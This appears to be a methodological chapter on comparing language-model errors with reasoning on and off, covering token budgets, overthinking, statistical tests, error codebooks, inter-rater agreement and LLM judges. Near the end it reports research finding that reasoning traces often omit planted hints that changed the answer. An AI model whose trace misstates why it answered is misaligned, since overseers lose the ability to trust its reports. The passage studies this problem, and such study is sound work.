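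Training a model on reasoning traces can also change the answers it gives without reasoning. Kou and colleagues study how models understand words such as "some". Most people who hear "Some boys play" conclude that not all of them do, although strictly speaking "some" allows "all". With reasoning off, the base version of OLMo-3 drew this conclusion 76 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent after training on reasoning traces.

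### What else changes with the switch

The most serious confound is the token budget, the limit on how much a model may write. A model that reaches the limit before it finishes reasoning can do worse than one that answers without reasoning. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a model tested on exam questions that include pictures scored 68.9 percent with reasoning off, 61.6 percent with reasoning limited to 1,024 tokens, and 76.0 percent with a limit of about 16,000. A researcher who tested only the 1,024-token limit would have concluded that reasoning lowers the model's score.

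The reasoning budget also reversed the result in the "some" experiments. Compared with reasoning off, Qwen3-8B drew the everyday conclusion 37 points more often with 128 tokens of reasoning, 22 points less often with 1,024 tokens, and 28 points less often when it could stop reasoning on its own.

One response is to give both modes the same token budget. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that, with matched budgets, the models generally did better without the thinking section when tokens were scarce. Without matching, reasoning did better on most question sets. Matching budgets shows which mode makes better use of a given number of tokens. But researchers who want to learn what kinds of error remain after reasoning need to let the model finish, so they should set a generous limit and count the runs that hit it.

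Runs that reach the limit without giving an answer can make up most of a model's recorded errors. In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 2,250 engineering problems each and marked a problem wrong if the model gave no answer within the limit. One model, GLM-5.3, lost 5 percent of the available marks, and 4.4 percent of its responses were empty because it had reached the limit. Empty responses need their own category because they are neither slips nor misapplied rules.

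The answer format can matter as much as the reasoning budget. When Kou and colleagues asked for yes or no, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew the everyday conclusion from "some" 21 points more often at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. When they offered three options, it drew that conclusion 5 points less often at the highest setting. The format may not fully explain this difference, because the three-option version asked what follows from the sentence rather than what the speaker believes. It is safest to keep the question and answer format identical in both modes. Kou and colleagues required every response to end with a line giving the chosen option, which also lets one grader handle both modes.

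Temperature is harder to hold constant. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some models force their default temperature when reasoning is on and do not accept zero. Where users can choose, developers may recommend different values for each mode. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompt the same in both modes but used the recommended temperatures for Qwen3, 0.7 with reasoning off and 0.6 with it on. This small difference affects occasional slips more than errors that recur in nearly every run.

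### Four outcomes for each question

Answering each question with reasoning on and off gives four possible outcomes. The model can be right both times, wrong both times, right only with reasoning on, or right only with reasoning off. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the same four groups in *Thinking in a Crowd*. Yang and colleagues call the third outcome correction and the fourth overthinking.

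The table shows their results, scaled to 1,000 questions, for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the number of them is a common measure of its size.

| | Right with reasoning on | Wrong with reasoning on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with reasoning off | 601 | 77 | 678 |
| Wrong with reasoning off | 118 | 204 | 322 |
| Total | 719 | 281 | 1,000 |

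With reasoning on, accuracy rose from 67.8 to 71.8 percent (71.9 in the table because of rounding). Correction, where a wrong answer became right, added 11.8 points, and overthinking, where a right answer became wrong, took away 7.7. Nearly one answer in five therefore changed. Of the 281 errors left with reasoning on, 77, or more than a quarter, are on questions the model answered correctly without it.

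Each of the two effects is a rate multiplied by the number of answers at risk. Only a wrong answer can improve, and only a right one can get worse. If the model gets *R* questions right and *W* wrong with reasoning off, out of *N*, then

gain = (correction rate × *W* − overthinking rate × *R*) / *N*

Without reasoning, Qwen 7B answered 32.2 percent of the questions wrong and 67.8 percent right. Reasoning corrected 36.5 percent of the wrong answers (the correction rate), or 11.8 percent of all questions, and changed 11.4 percent of the right answers to wrong ones (the overthinking rate), or 7.7 percent of all questions.

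The formula also explains why reasoning can seem to stop helping as a model improves. With the same two rates, a model that was already right on 76 percent of questions would gain nothing, because it would have few wrong answers left to fix and reasoning would spoil as many right answers as it fixed. A small gain on an easy test is therefore not evidence that the model reasons badly.

"Overthinking" describes cases in which a right answer becomes wrong with more reasoning, but second-guessing is not the only cause. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared smaller and larger reasoning budgets on competition problems and examined 80 cases in which a right answer had become wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly abandoned the right answer. In one of these, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then raised the possibility that it had overcounted and changed its answer to 198. In the other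 26 cases, the reasoning went in a different direction or the output broke down.

### Fifteen models and the effect of size

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four-option multiple-choice questions: 14,042 from MMLU (a broad exam set), 2,985 from MathQA and 1,273 from MedQA. On MMLU, reasoning lowered the accuracy of two small models, Qwen 1.5B and Gemma 2B, made no real difference to LLaMA 1B, and raised the accuracy of the other twelve by up to 7.9 points. Accuracy rose much more on MathQA, by 21 to 40 points, while the change on MedQA ranged from a loss of 8.5 points to a gain of 14.3. All of these models are well behind today's leading ones.

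The next table gives the MMLU results, in percent, for the two families with the widest range of sizes. The last column, explained below, is not from the paper.

| Model | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Correction rate | Overthinking rate | Overthinking rate from guessing again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9 | 50.0 | 29.9 | 32.8 | 21.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 60.9 | 63.0 | 35.9 | 19.7 | 16.1 |
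| Qwen 7B | 67.8 | 71.8 | 36.5 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 14B | 75.2 | 78.7 | 36.5 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5 | 81.1 | 33.9 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| LLaMA 1B | 35.1 | 35.1 | 29.4 | 52.6 | 46.2 |
| LLaMA 3B | 52.4 | 55.9 | 35.9 | 25.9 | 22.7 |
| LLaMA 8B | 60.3 | 65.7 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 16.5 |
| LLaMA 70B | 81.1 | 82.4 | 38.1 | 7.2 | 5.8 |

Beyond the smallest models, the correction rate hardly changes with size, but the overthinking rate falls steeply as models get larger. Yang and colleagues conclude that size makes reasoning significantly more "prudent" and only moderately more "intelligent". They also treat accuracy with reasoning off as a measure of knowledge, which is a separate and more doubtful assumption.

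Guessing could explain much of the pattern. Suppose a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest. With four options, it makes an average of one lucky guess for every three wrong ones, so if it gets *W* questions wrong, about *W*/3 of its *R* right answers are lucky. If reasoning only makes the model guess again, three quarters of the lucky answers become wrong (*W*/4) and a quarter of the wrong answers become right (also *W*/4). Accuracy stays the same, but the overthinking rate is *W*/4 divided by *R*.

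The last column of the table gives the rate that guessing predicts, which is close to the measured rate for most of the models. Small models may lose more of their right answers mainly because more of those answers were lucky guesses. The calculation is crude because models' wrong answers are not spread evenly over the options. It also doesn't explain why Qwen 1.5B lost many more right answers than guessing predicts, or why 14 of the 15 models corrected more than the 25 percent of errors that guessing would fix. Yang and colleagues ran each mode only once, so we can't tell from their data how many of the lost answers the model could have given reliably.

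### Why shares mislead

The four cells record whether an answer was right, but not the type of error. A natural next step is to label the errors in each mode and compare the mix of error types. Many comparisons go wrong here because they report the mix in percentages.

Take a constructed set of 1,000 questions on which a model makes 300 errors with reasoning off and 120 with it on.

| Type of error | Reasoning off | Share | Reasoning on | Share |
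|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 180 | 60% | 30 | 25% |
| Rule misapplications | 70 | 23% | 55 | 46% |
| Other | 50 | 17% | 35 | 29% |
| All errors | 300 | 100% | 120 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the share of rule misapplications doubles, from 23 to 46 percent, even though there are 15 fewer of them. Their share rises because slips fall much faster. Shares must add up to 100 percent, so when one type's share falls, the combined share of the others has to grow, even if their counts fall too. The doubled share therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models misapply rules more often. Counts per 1,000 questions avoid this problem because they measure each type of error separately.

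The percentages of each error type in one mode alone are even weaker evidence of the effect of reasoning. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, classified the errors that the model Vision-R1 made on questions about images after full reasoning. About 55 percent were errors of perception, such as misreading a chart, and 33 percent were errors of logic. But the model might have misread the same charts without reasoning, so the researchers also stopped it at earlier points and asked for an immediate answer. Many of the perception errors disappeared. This comparison is evidence about the effect of reasoning, though Tian and colleagues call the measure loose because a question counted as recovered if any one of several early answers was right.

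Error counts don't show how results changed on individual questions. If rule misapplications fall from 70 to 55, reasoning might have fixed 15 and left the rest unchanged, or it might have fixed many more and created new ones. To find out, researchers have to compare each question's results in the two modes. The next table does this for the constructed set, with reasoning-off results in the rows and reasoning-on results in the columns.

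| Reasoning off | Right | Slip | Rule misapplication | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 673 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 700 |
| Slip | 155 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 180 |
| Rule misapplication | 28 | 4 | 34 | 4 | 70 |
| Other | 24 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 50 |
| Total | 880 | 30 | 55 | 35 | 1,000 |

Of the 55 rule misapplications with reasoning on, only 34 were also rule misapplications with reasoning off. Of the other 21, 10 are on questions the model had answered correctly without reasoning, and 8 are on questions where it had made a slip. A slip can turn into a rule misapplication if the answer without reasoning contained both errors. For example, a model might wrongly refund 75 percent of a sale ticket and also miscalculate the amount. If reasoning corrects the calculation, the wrong rule is the only error left.

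The table also gives the correction rate for each type: 86 percent for slips (155 of 180), 40 percent for rule misapplications (28 of 70) and 48 percent for the rest. The overall rate of 69 percent is far from all three. It would fall if slips made up a smaller share of the errors, even if the model corrected each type at the same rate.

### How much would have changed anyway

Even these rates may have little to do with reasoning. In the theater example, Model A gave the right refund in 17 of 20 runs, and Model B, which misapplied a rule, gave it in 3 of 20. Suppose a researcher collects the wrong answers from one run of each model and asks the same questions again, still with reasoning off. Model A would now answer correctly on about 85 percent of the questions where it had slipped, and Model B on about 15 percent of those where it had misapplied a rule. If the second run had used reasoning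 and reasoning had no effect, the researcher would see the same rates and might wrongly conclude that reasoning corrects slips but does little for misapplied rules.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably prevent scores from varying between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran agents ten times under identical settings and found that their scores still varied at temperature zero, in some cases more than at a higher temperature. An improvement of 3 points between single runs could be chance. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also found variation even with fully deterministic token selection. When it accounted for repeated runs, the differences in quality between reasoning-effort settings were no longer statistically reliable.

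Chance affects the correction and overthinking rates more than it affects the gain. If reasoning makes no difference to a question, the answer is as likely to change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so chance changes tend to cancel out in the gain but inflate both rates. With 14,042 questions, Qwen 7B's 4-point gain has a standard error of only about 0.4 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to which questions happened to be on the test. The 11.8 points of corrections and 7.7 points of overthinking that produce this gain are less reliable because chance changes inflate both.

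The usual test for a gain of this kind is McNemar's test, which ignores the questions on which the two modes agree and checks whether the rest split evenly. In a worked example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes 8 of 20 items and breaks 1. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 4 percent of the time. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) uses the same test to compare reasoning conditions on 304 matched queries. But as *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out, the test treats each outcome as fixed, so it can't show how much another run would differ, which can be measured only by repeating the runs.

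In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a medical AI agent changes its decisions when only the patient's demographic description changes. To measure how much decisions vary between repeated runs, they reran identical cases ten times. The agent's decision differed in 8.7 percent of the pairs of runs, and the figure ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent across six models. They call this rate the instability floor. The same arithmetic applies to comparing answers with reasoning on and off.

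If a model gets a question right with probability *p*, two runs under the same conditions will disagree on whether they get it right with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For Model A, this floor is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 26 percent. Between two different conditions, the expected rate of disagreement is the average of their floors plus the square of the change in *p*. Because the change is squared, a real effect can be hard to see. If reasoning raised Model A's chance of a right answer from 85 to 95 percent, the square would add only 1 percentage point. The floor with reasoning on would also be lower, so the two modes would disagree on just 18.5 percent of pairs, less often than two runs with reasoning off. Comparing accuracy in the two modes would reveal an improvement that counting changed answers would miss.

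The practical remedy is to run every question several times in each mode and build the tracking table twice, once comparing reasoning off with reasoning on and once comparing two reasoning-off runs. Suppose that in the constructed set, a second reasoning-off run gets 110 of the 180 slip questions and 10 of the 70 rule questions right. The reasoning-on run got 155 and 28 right, so it corrected 45 more slips and 18 more rule misapplications than the rerun. That difference is about a quarter of each type, although reasoning corrected 86 percent of slips and 40 percent of rule misapplications.

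Repeated runs also make smaller effects detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant when the analysis ignores which problems each model solved. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of problems, so rerunning the same 164 cannot remove it.

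## Labelling errors from the reasoning text, and how far to trust the labels

Sorting 300 errors into slips, rule misapplications and other types, as in the constructed comparison, requires someone to decide what went wrong in each case. Running behavioral tests on every wrong answer is slow, so researchers usually read the reasoning trace and label the error they find there. People who do this agree almost perfectly on whether an answer is wrong but much less on why, and fairly ordinary labeling errors can distort the effects researchers are trying to measure.

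### Writing the codebook

A codebook gives labelers written instructions on what each category means and how to decide close cases. The most useful entries describe something a labeler can point to in the text. *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity*, which classified Korean accident reports, listed typical findings for each category, such as insufficient training on operating rules. Its labelers marked a category present only if the report explicitly identified such a finding as a cause.

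A codebook for the theater's ticket refunds might look like this.

| Label | What the trace has to show | Close case |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The right method, then a step that doesn't carry it out | Copying £84 as £48 is a slip, because the price was in the question |
| Lapse | A condition that the model states and accepts, then leaves out | If the model never mentions the condition, label it a rule misapplication |
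| Rule misapplication | A familiar rule used where it doesn't hold, or a faulty rule | If the model only recalls the refund rate wrongly, label it a missing fact |
| Knowledge-based mistake | A method worked out for a case that no rule covers, which fails | If the model just applies the standard refund, label it a rule misapplication |
| Missing-fact error | A necessary fact that the model guesses or gets wrong | If the prompt contained the fact, choose another label |
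| Undetermined | Two labels that fit equally well | – |

The hardest errors to label are those where the model states an exception in its trace and then fails to apply it. For example, a model notes that the customer has a sale ticket and that sale tickets are not refundable, but two lines later it calculates 75 percent of £84 and offers £63. Under the table's definitions this is a lapse, because the model had stated and accepted the exception. Another researcher could reasonably call it a rule misapplication, because the model applied the usual refund rule instead of the exception. Either label is workable if the researchers choose it before they see the results.

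The codebook also has to specify which error to label, because one trace can contain many. In Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to competition mathematics problems, human annotators marked about four of every nine steps as wrong. Labeling the first error is simplest, but in a long trace the model may correct it a few lines later. An error is decisive if correcting it and redoing the later steps gives the right answer. If a model writes that 75 percent of £84 is £62, corrects this to £63 and then offers £63 for a sale ticket, its first error is a slip, but its decisive error is a rule misapplication. The decisive error is better for comparing causes because it is the one a remedy would have to prevent. Sometimes no single error is decisive. If a model copies the price as £48 and also uses another theater's rate, fixing either error alone leaves the answer wrong, so labelers should record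 both.

When each wrong answer gets only one label, the rule for choosing that label can determine how common each kind of error appears. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had a Claude model judge 2,316 answers that twelve models gave to math problems in eleven languages. For each wrong answer, the judge looked separately for evidence of several kinds of failure. One was "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a required part of the problem and then drops or misuses it, which is close to a lapse. A program then assigned a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Half of the wrong answers had evidence for more than one category, so collapse made up anywhere from 26 to 76 percent of failures, depending on which category the program checked first.

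An "undetermined" label works only if the instructions explain when to use it. Beesetty asked native speakers to check some of the judge's labels. The first group never chose "not sure" in 179 judgments, and a second group chose "unclear" in 21 of 142. Researchers should report how many labels were undetermined and check whether their conclusion holds if they assign all of those cases to one category or all of them to the other.

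Labelers should also be able to report that a question is faulty. One problem in the same study asks what percentage of a group of puppies have spots. In the English text, all 702 of Ibrahim's puppies do, but the Bengali and Chinese translations omit this fact. Models that read those translations typically answered 11 percent, which was correct for the text they had, while the answer key gave 89 percent. Across 32 answers to two versions of this problem, the judge found collapse in 27, while one group of human reviewers found it in four and the other in eight.

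### Hiding the condition and using two labelers

Labelers who expect reasoning to prevent slips may find fewer slips in the reasoning-on runs, so labelers should not know which condition a run came from. Hiding the condition is fairly easy when comparing two reasoning budgets, although the length of the trace can reveal it. It is impossible when only one of the runs has a trace.

Researchers can still check how much the trace influenced the labels by scoring the responses again with the trace hidden. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a study of how instructions to pursue profit affect models' decisions, did this for all 3,600 of its trials. The labels stayed the same in 94 percent of trials, and the main effect changed from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. But those labels described how permissive a response was, which readers can mostly judge from the response itself. A label for the cause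 of an error depends much more on the trace.

At least two people should label some of the same cases independently. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking* shows how to do this without having two people label every case. Two researchers classified 20 hospital investigations together, settling how to read the categories, and then classified another 40 separately. Their agreement on those 40 was high enough for one of them to classify the rest alone.

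### Cohen's kappa

Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the labelers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The next table shows how Beesetty's judge and the first group of native speakers labeled 142 wrong answers for compositional collapse.

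| | Reviewer: collapse | Reviewer: no collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: no collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The judge and the reviewers both found collapse in 38 answers and both rejected it in 34, so they agreed on 72 answers, or 50.7 percent. The judge found collapse in 66.2 percent of the answers and the reviewers in 36.6 percent, so by chance both would find it in 0.662 × 0.366, or 24.2 percent, and both would reject it in 0.338 × 0.634, or 21.4 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 45.7 percent, and kappa is (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09. On whether the answers were right or wrong, the same judge and reviewers had a kappa of 0.93.

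Kappa can mislead when nearly every case gets the same label. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked the labels on 25 traces and agreed about 93 percent of the time, yet their kappa was only 0.067 because they marked almost everything "correct". If two labelers each call 96 percent of cases correct, they will agree on about 92 percent by chance, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. It is best to publish the full table of labels along with kappa, so that readers can see whether a low value reflects real disagreement or a rare category.

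A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right, because two annotators whose instructions contain the same misleading example may make the same mistakes.

### What happened when accident investigators tried this

Safety specialists have used labels of this kind for much longer. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) from Reason's work to analyze military aviation accidents. It has 19 categories on four levels, from individual acts to the organization. Its "skill-based errors" are roughly slips and lapses, and its "decision errors" are roughly mistakes.

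Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, gave 95 short statements from accident reports to 125 people who had just finished a two-day HFACS course. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for many labellers, was 0.79 for choosing the level and 0.67 for choosing among the 19 categories, but only 0.56 for skill-based errors and 0.46 for decision errors, the lowest of all. For the five statements that most people called decision errors, between 2 and 31 percent chose "skill-based error" instead. When 59 of the participants repeated the task two weeks later, they chose the same category about 78 percent of the time.

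One of the statements described a forklift driver who underestimated a container's weight, causing the forklift to tip over. Seventy-three percent of the participants called this a perceptual error, 20 percent a decision error and 7 percent a skill-based error. Participants couldn't tell from the sentence whether the driver misjudged the weight by eye or planned the lift badly, so more training could not have settled the disagreement.

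Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, the journal version of this study, that the system was reliable overall but that training could improve. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* after reviewing earlier studies, most of which reported acceptable agreement. Two of those three reviewers created the system. Still, the overall figures are good for a scheme with 19 categories, but reliability is lowest at the boundary between slips and mistakes, the distinction that matters most for comparing runs with reasoning on and off.

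Labelers do worse when they have to find the errors themselves in a longer account. O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, asked 123 naval aviators to explain one of two accidents using the US Defense Department's version of HFACS, which has 147 detailed codes. They mostly agreed about which codes did not apply, but on the codes that at least half of them chose, agreement never reached 0.6 on a scale like kappa's. An average over all 147 codes would have hidden this low agreement, because nearly all the codes were irrelevant to any one accident. Burnham, of the Air Force Safety Center, later wrote that the US Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because this version of HFACS was unreliable.

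A reasoning trace is more like O'Connor's accident accounts than Ergai's one-line statements. It can be thousands of words long, and the labeler has to find the error before classifying it.

### Language models as labelers

Labelling that much text by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model label the traces and check a sample against human labels. Agreement depends heavily on what the label describes. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), the label recorded whether a model mostly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. This is plain from the text, and agreement was nearly perfect. In *RFEval* (2026), the label recorded whether a model explicitly identified a flaw that the researchers had planted in a piece of reasoning, which was somewhat harder to judge.

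Agreement was lower still when labelers had to choose from a long list of causes or strategies. *AlphaDiana* (2026) applied 17 error codes to the work of AI agents. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) sorted answers to riddles into 13 types, and *Learning How to Cube* (2026) classified 50 traces by the main heuristic the model used. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each.

| Study | What the label describes | Two people | Model and person |
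|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* | Tries to solve the problem or gives up | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| *RFEval* | Identifies a planted flaw | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Beesetty, original instructions | Notices a detail, then drops or misuses it | 0.66 | 0.07–0.09 |
| Beesetty, human instructions | The same | 0.66 | 0.54–0.64 |
| *AlphaDiana* | 17 error codes | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| *CulturalRiddles* | 13 answer types | 0.31–0.41 | 0.38–0.52 |
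| *Learning How to Cube* | Main heuristic | 0.37 | 0.45–0.48 |

In most rows, the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Matching people is a low standard when they agree with each other at only 0.4, though researchers often treat it as evidence that the model is a good judge. In such cases it is sensible to rely less on the labels, as *CulturalRiddles* does by using its error types only to describe the answers.

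Beesetty's results are the exception because of the judge's prompt. The judge's original instructions defined collapse more broadly than the human instructions did, and used different examples and answer formats. When the same Claude model received the human instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group of reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the same answers. Without a second person's labels, a low kappa between a model and one person therefore doesn't show which of them is at fault, or whether the category is unusable.

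Some errors are also much easier to see than others. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which examined AI agents doing industrial tasks, found that a model and human annotators agreed fairly well (a kappa of at least 0.595) on errors visible in one place. For errors that required comparing different steps, kappa was at most 0.211. A reader can spot a miscopied number by looking at the original, but to recognize a lapse, they have to connect a calculation to a condition that the model may have stated many pages earlier.

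Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *REASONINGLENS*, avoided the problem of human disagreement by having a model insert known errors into 130 otherwise sound traces, which people then checked. The best of five judges found 86 percent of the "formal" errors, such as bad arithmetic or syntax, but only 48 percent of the logical ones. If a judge with these rates were given 100 arithmetic errors and 100 logical ones, it would report 86 and 48, and the model that made them would seem worse at arithmetic than at logic. Natural errors may be easier or harder to find than these artificial ones.

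Looking only at the structure of a trace doesn't solve this. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, turned traces into wordless diagrams of which steps depended on which. A program trained on these diagrams correctly predicted whether the final answer was right in 65 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model. However, it recognized only about 8 percent of the steps that another model had labeled as hallucinated, because those errors were in the text that the diagrams left out.

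### Reasoning Jury

Using several judges is one way to miss fewer errors. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, divide each trace into numbered steps and give it to a panel of models. Each model independently lists the defects it finds, with the step, an explanation, a severity rating and a quotation. Then either one model merges the findings or the panel debates them. A moderator runs the debate without seeing the problem or the trace, so that the moderator's opinion of the mathematics doesn't affect who gets to speak.

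The main test used Hard2Verify and its human labels for each step. The score, called balanced F1, combines the share of faulty steps that a judge finds and the share of sound steps that it leaves alone. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 on its own and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. A single copy of gpt-oss-120b, a much cheaper open model, scored at most about 69, but three copies that debated their findings scored 82.3. Judging all 200 solutions this way cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for one pass by Opus. (Newer models have since replaced these.)

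The improvement came mostly from finding more errors. Opus alone missed more than a third of the faulty steps, although it was usually right about those it flagged. A majority vote made the results worse, because the judges rarely flagged exactly the same step. Pooling every defect that any judge reported gave most of the improvement, so the debate added little to the score. On DeltaBench, a larger set that includes coding and general reasoning, the jury scored only 61.5 and Opus 58.4.

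For classifying errors, the main limitation is that these scores measure whether the jury found the right step, not whether it correctly explained what went wrong there. Wang and colleagues tested the explanations indirectly by giving a model the jury's comments on 877 of its own traces and having it solve the problems again. The model was right 71.2 percent of the time when told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2 percent when it also got the explanations and severity ratings. The comments evidently contained useful information, but a helpful comment can still put an error in the wrong category. A jury is a good way to find the step that a human labeler should read.

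### How mislabeling distorts a comparison

Random labeling errors distort the comparison between reasoning on and off even if the judge makes them at the same rate in both conditions, because the number of model errors it could mislabel differs between the two.

In the constructed set of 1,000 questions, reasoning cut slips from 180 to 30 and rule misapplications from 70 to 55. Suppose a judge mislabels 20 percent of slips as rule misapplications and 10 percent of rule misapplications as slips, both with and without reasoning. It would then count 0.9 × 70 + 0.2 × 180 = 99 rule misapplications without reasoning and 0.9 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 = 55.5 with it.

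| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True slips | 180 | 30 | 150 |
| Reported slips | 151 | 29.5 | 121.5 |
| True rule misapplications | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Reported rule misapplications | 99 | 55.5 | 43.5 |

The reported fall in rule misapplications is nearly three times the true one. Most of it comes from arithmetic slips that the judge had mislabelled as rule misapplications and that reasoning then corrected. The reported figures would lead a reader to conclude that reasoning is good at stopping models from misapplying rules, when it mostly fixed their arithmetic.

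On the 250 slips and rule misapplications with reasoning off, this judge's kappa against the true labels is about 0.62, higher than human labelers achieved on most of the detailed schemes in the table of judges. Labels with a kappa that many researchers would accept can therefore still produce a badly wrong estimate of the effect.

If researchers know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the counts. Let *a* be the share of slips that it calls rule misapplications, *b* the share of rule misapplications that it calls slips, and *R*′ and *S*′ the reported numbers of rule misapplications and slips. Then the true number of rule misapplications is

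*R* = [(1 − *a*)*R*′ − *aS*′] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With reasoning off, this gives (0.8 × 99 − 0.2 × 151) / 0.7 = 70, the correct count. But the correction is sensitive to its inputs. If the researchers estimate *a* as 15 percent instead of 20, they get 82 rule misapplications with reasoning off and 57 with it on, a fall of 25 instead of 15. They also need separate estimates of *a* and *b* for each condition, because a judge may make different mistakes when it reads a long trace.

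To estimate these rates, researchers need a sample of errors whose labels come from somewhere other than the judge. Behavioral tests can supply them.

### Runs that leave no trace

With reasoning off, a model may answer the sale ticket question with only "£63", leaving no reasoning text from which to label the error. But comparing error types with and without reasoning requires labels for both conditions.

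Labelling the reasoning-on errors from their traces and the reasoning-off errors some other way could make the difference between the two methods look like an effect of reasoning. Such a difference can be large. When Beesetty's judge, a Claude model, labelled the same answers under two sets of instructions, the two sets of labels agreed at a kappa of only 0.20.

Asking the model afterwards how it got £63 doesn't help much, because its explanation is new text written after the answer. Some models write out a few steps even with reasoning off, but a study that used only those runs would leave out the shortest answers, where written steps might have made the most difference.

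The sound approach is to run the same behavioral tests on errors in both conditions and base the comparison on the results. The traces also help in choosing which test to try first, and disagreements between trace labels and test results show which of the judge's labels need correcting.

### When a trace misreports the cause

Everything so far assumes that the trace faithfully reflects what produced the answer. Most experiments that test this assumption control what causes the answer and check whether the trace mentions it.

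Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning traces reveal what changed a model's answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints to the answer in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The rest of the traces gave other grounds for the answer. A labeler who read one of them would have attributed the error to its reasoning about chemistry or history, when the model had followed the hint.

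Misleading traces also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gave models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened on 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. These results are compatible with those of the planted-hint study, since a model can be consistent on ordinary comparisons and still fail to mention a hint it used. Both studies tested models that are now well out of date, so the exact rates matter less than how much they vary with the model and the situation.

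*RFEval* intervenes on the reasoning instead of the question. It gives the model flawed reasoning and checks which answer the model's own reasoning, explanation and final answer each support. If the reasoning supports one option and the final answer is another, something other than the written reasoning probably determined the answer. People agreed closely on which option each part supported (kappa of 0.92), so this kind of mismatch is easier to label than most causes of error.

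Flawed steps and wrong answers don't always occur together in ordinary use either. Wang and colleagues had their jury examine 1,920 traces that Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, wrote for 30 competition problems. The jury flagged at least one defect in 505 (about a third) of the 1,536 traces that ended in a right answer, and found none in 12 (3 percent) of the 384 that ended in a wrong answer.

These figures include minor defects and depend on the jury, whose findings nobody had checked against human labels on these problems. Defects the jury rated as fatal were about 14 times as common per trace when the answer was wrong as when it was right. When a right answer follows a flawed step, the model may have noticed the error later, or the step may not have mattered. Either may also be true of a flawed step before a wrong answer, so a labeler who picks the most conspicuous of five flaws in a trace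 may pick one that had nothing to do with the result.

Some providers show users only a model-written summary of the trace. A summary can easily omit a miscopied digit or a condition that the model mentioned once. In Beesetty's study, missing text caused problems even for the simplest label, whether an answer was correct. The judge and the first reviewers disagreed on that label in only four cases, and all four involved a transcript that had been cut short.

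### What a trace label can support

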